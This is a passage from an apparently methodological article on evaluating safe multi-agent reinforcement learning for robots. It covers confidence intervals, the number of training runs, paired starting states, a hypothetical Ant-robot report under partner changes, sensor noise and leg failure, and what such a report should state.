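Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much the robot runs. At 20 steps per second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 50 seconds, so a robot running all day would complete 1,728 episodes. A rate of 0.1% would mean one or two violations per day.

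When a test finds violations, a confidence interval is more informative than the violation rate alone. If 10 of 100 episodes contain a violation, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice, runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

These calculations assume that the episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions of interest. If a team with deterministic policies starts 100 times from the same saved state in a simulator with no randomness, the evaluator records the same episode 100 times.

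### Trained teams and episodes

Running more episodes with one trained team gives a better estimate of that team's constraint cost, but it isn't evidence about the team that the next training run will produce. This may not matter to an engineer deploying a particular team, who can measure its constraint cost over thousands of episodes. A researcher who claims that an algorithm produces safe teams needs to test teams from many training runs.

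For the second claim, the number of training runs is the effective sample size. Suppose R teams run E episodes each. If the teams' true mean costs have standard deviation σ_T, and the costs of episodes within a team have standard deviation σ_E, the standard error of the overall mean is

√[ σ_T²/R + σ_E²/(R × E) ]

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. With σ_T = 5 and σ_E = 20, it changes as follows:

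| Teams | Episodes per team | Total episodes | Standard error of mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 1.4 |

Spreading the original 500 episodes over more teams narrows the interval, but running ten times as many episodes with the same five teams hardly does. Treating the 500 episodes in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 and an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

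The formula for zero violations also applies to teams. If all five teams in a study stay within their limit, up to 45% of new training runs could still exceed it. With ten teams, the upper bound is 26%, and with 20 it is 14%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this kind of uncertainty properly. When all 50 of its training seeds succeed, it gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the probability that a new seed will succeed.

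In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) treated episodes and training runs as separate levels. They trained five game-playing algorithms 100 times each and scored every run by its mean return over 100 episodes after training. They then sampled smaller sets of runs to see what a typical study might have reported. Results from a handful of runs varied enough to reverse some published comparisons. They recommend reporting intervals and publishing the result of every run. They argue that fixing the random seeds does not solve the problem, because it does not show how the algorithm would perform with other seeds.

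*CRAX* (2026), a study of fast simulators for safe reinforcement learning, trained each baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval for the final score extended about 90% above and below the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative teams and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. *How much can change in a year?*, a follow-up with more papers, found that many of these problems remained. Gorsane and colleagues propose ten training runs as a default, with 32 episodes at each evaluation during training and 320 for the final result. This is a good starting point, but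 the protocol was designed for reward, and two parts of it need changing for safety:

- The final 320 episodes use the best policy found during training. If "best" means the highest return, this could select a checkpoint that exceeds the cost limit. A safer rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest reward among those within the limit, then measure its cost on new episodes.
- The protocol summarises results with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of the runs. Suppose eight teams have mean costs of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 90. Their interquartile mean is 3.5, but their ordinary mean is 14.1. The discarded team is the one that matters most.

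Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each value. This plot suits cost well, because the height of the curve at the cost limit is the share of teams that broke their constraint.

### The same starting states

An evaluator can estimate the gap more precisely by running the same frozen teams from the same starting states under both conditions. In an invented example, five teams have these mean costs:

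| Team | Training conditions | New partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 10 | 4 |

If the evaluator ignores which costs belong to the same team, the 95% interval for the gap is −0.3 to 8.3, so the new partner might have no effect. The five differences vary much less than the costs, so an interval based on them is narrower, from 2.8 to 5.2.

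Using the same starting states in both conditions reduces the noise from differences between episodes. A start close to a wall is likely to be hard with either partner, so much of that difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one constraint cost from the other. With separate sets of starting states, one condition could get more of the hard ones by chance.

The benefit of sharing starts depends on the correlation ρ between the two costs from the same start. If both costs have standard deviation σ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 12.6, compared with 28.3 for separate starts. For one team, 100 shared starts would then give as precise an estimate of the gap as 500 separate ones.

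*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that pairing reduces variance when paired outcomes are positively correlated, but not when they are unrelated, though its evidence comes from a single economic simulator. Correlation may be low for a running robot, since a small early difference can lead to a completely different episode. Using the same random draws for sensor noise and physics may raise it. To keep those draws matched, the evaluator should use a separate random number generator for each source of randomness. With a shared generator, a partner that uses one extra random number would shift all the later ones.

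Comparing the gaps of two algorithms takes more training runs than showing that one algorithm has a gap, because the two algorithms produce different teams. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, calculates that detecting a difference between two methods takes about 16 seeds per method when the difference equals the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples that number. If the gaps of teams trained with the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a difference of 2 between two algorithms takes about 16 teams per algorithm, and detecting a difference of 1 takes about 63. A study with five teams can often show that a large gap exists, but it can seldom rank algorithms by their gaps.

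### A model report

The report below is for a hypothetical algorithm, and every number in it is invented. Ten teams each control a four-legged Ant in a task with a speed threshold. The limit on the mean number of unsafe steps per episode is 10. Each team runs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps under each condition, from the same 100 starting states.

- A violation is an episode with more than 10 unsafe steps, and safe success means covering a fixed distance without a violation.
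- The new partner controls the left hind leg. It comes from a further training run, with a different run for each team.
- The noise is a random error in every joint angle of all four legs.
- In the failure test, the left hind leg is limp from the start.

The worst 5% is calculated for each team and then averaged over the ten teams. The longest run is the longest in any of the 1,000 episodes.

| Condition | Reward | Mean cost | Violation rate | Worst 5% | Longest run | Safe success | Gap in mean cost (95% interval) |
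|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 1,200 | 6.0 | 5% | 82 | 30 | 92% | |
| New partner | 1,160 | 9.0 | 15% | 90 | 85 | 80% | 3.0 (1.6 to 4.4) |
| Noise up to 1° | 1,190 | 7.0 | 6% | 84 | 31 | 91% | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) |
| Noise up to 2° | 1,180 | 18.0 | 40% | 125 | 34 | 57% | 12.0 (8.4 to 15.6) |
| Noise up to 4° | 1,010 | 55.0 | 90% | 210 | 48 | 7% | 49.0 (39.0 to 59.0) |
| One limp leg | 210 | 0.4 | 1% | 8 | 9 | 2% | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.0) |

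With a new partner, the violation rate triples from 5% to 15%. The mean cost of 9.0 is under the limit, so a table with only that column would make the teams look as if they were still safe. The worst 5% changes little, so the main change is that bad episodes happen more often. The longest run also grows from 30 steps to 85, or just over four seconds at 20 steps per second.

Even the claim about the mean is uncertain. If the ten teams' mean costs have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval for the mean cost with a new partner is 6.9 to 11.1, which includes the limit. Some of the ten teams could well exceed the limit, so the full report should list each team's cost.

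This row also shows that another common statistic, the average excess over the limit in violating episodes, can fall when teams become less safe. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* calls it the violation magnitude. Suppose the non-violating episodes average 2 unsafe steps in both conditions. The violating ones then average 82 unsafe steps with the original partner and about 49 with the new one, so the violation magnitude falls from 72 to 39 because the new partner adds many milder violations.

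With sensor noise of 1°, the interval for the gap includes both zero and a rise of 2.3, so this row does not show that an error of 1° is harmless. At 2°, the whole interval is above zero and the mean cost is well over the limit. An engineer could rule out a sensor with an error of 2°, but would need data from more teams to be sure about 1°.

The robot with one limp leg has the lowest cost in the table, but only because it can barely move, as its reward and safe success rate show.

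The intervals come from the ten differences between teams' mean costs, using Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of teams but assumes that the differences are roughly normal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, and Student's t where its assumptions hold. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average varies, which requires fewer assumptions but more data. With very few teams, its intervals can also be too narrow, as Agarwal and colleagues found with three runs, because resampling cannot produce a dangerous team if the original sample has none.

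If a table reports five gaps and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 25%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which here means using 99% intervals. The interval for the new partner would widen to 0.9–5.1 and remain above zero.

The differences in this example are independent because the teams were mixed using ten further runs. If the ten teams had swapped legs with each other, one dangerous policy could have raised the cost of several mixed teams. An evaluator who reuses teams this way needs an interval that accounts for the shared policies, such as one computed by resampling whole training runs along with every mixed team they contributed to.

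### What the report must state

Gorsane and colleagues found that many papers omit basic details, such as how many evaluation episodes they used, and they provide templates for reporting them. For an execution-time gap, the details that most affect the result are:

- **The task:** the version of the suite, how it divides the robot among agents, what each agent observes, the episode length and what ends an episode.
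- **The cost:** the rule for an unsafe step, whether the total is discounted, whether it is a sum or an average over agents, the limit and the reason for choosing it.
- **Training:** the algorithm, the number of steps and independent runs, and any partners, noise or failures that the teams trained with.
- **The frozen team:** how the researchers chose the checkpoint, whether actions are sampled or deterministic, and whether observations keep their saved scaling.
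- **The change:** which agents it affects, when it starts, its size in physical units, and where any new partners came from.
- **The statistics:** the number of episodes per team, whether conditions share starting states, the definition of a violation and of success, and how the intervals were calculated.

Researchers should also publish the constraint cost at every step, or at least the full set of statistics for every episode. Readers could then apply a different limit or a different definition of a violation without repeating the experiment.

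### Who chooses the disturbances?

The six rows in the model report are partly arbitrary, because another evaluator might have tested a delay instead of noise, or a front leg instead of a hind leg, and found a different gap. Researchers could also run many tests and publish only those that favour their algorithm.

Gorsane and colleagues show that the choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. They reanalysed published results for 14 StarCraft maps, on which QMIX did better than VDN. When they kept only six of the maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, the difference disappeared. They recommend that benchmark designers fix a minimum set of tasks that everyone must use.

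A suite could also standardize its disturbance tests by requiring one partner change, one noise curve and one failure, and researchers could add tests for their intended application. A fixed set is still somewhat arbitrary, but it prevents researchers from choosing the tests after seeing the results. The report should list the results in separate rows, because an average would depend on how many noise levels researchers included.

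### Training on the tests

Once a test is public, researchers can train for it. This is partly desirable, since agents trained with sensor noise may become safer in the real world. A report can still include a table row for that noise if it states what the agents were trained with, but the row is no longer evidence of how they handle changes they did not encounter in training.

Published test partners are a bigger problem because an algorithm could learn to cooperate with those particular policies and still be unsafe with others. Gorsane and colleagues describe a proposal by Whiteson and colleagues to develop algorithms on one sample of environments and test them on another sample from the same distribution. The suite's designers could apply this idea to partners by publishing the method that produces them, along with some examples, and keeping the final test partners hidden. They would need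 to replace the hidden partners from time to time, since repeated submissions can reveal what works with them. Changing the test makes comparisons less precise, so a small fixed set remains useful alongside the hidden one.

### Robots that stand still

Ranking algorithms by cost or execution-time gap would favor robots that stand still, and training can produce such robots. Zhang and colleagues found that teams trained with heavy penalties for violations "forget the goal entirely" in a task where they had to pass through a corridor and reach targets.

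Safe success largely solves the problem, because a motionless robot scores zero. How well it works depends on where the evaluator sets the success threshold. If the Ant needs to cover only 1 m, it could shuffle forward, stop and still pass.

The measure can also be unfair after a failure, when stopping may be the right response. In that case the evaluator can report three outcomes separately: the robot succeeded safely, stopped safely without succeeding, or violated the safety condition. In the model report, the row for the limp leg would then show 2% safe success, 97% safe but unsuccessful episodes and 1% violations.

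### The price of more runs

Testing the six conditions in the model report takes 6 × 10 × 100 × 1,000 = 6 million steps. At 10 million steps per run, training the ten teams takes 100 million steps, and the ten further runs for new partners take another 100 million. The tests would add 3% to this training total.

Training runs therefore take most of the computation, which is a problem for a researcher who can run only three. Faster simulators help, and *CRAX* shows that 20 seeds per method are feasible on some safety tasks. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power alone will solve the problem, because researchers also move on to more demanding tasks.

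Researchers with a small budget would do better to reuse the trained teams as each other's partners and to test fewer tasks with more seeds. If even that exceeds the budget, they can still run several thousand episodes with each of their three teams and claim only that those teams are safe under the tested conditions. This claim is narrower than one about the algorithm, but an engineer who plans to install one of the three teams could use it.
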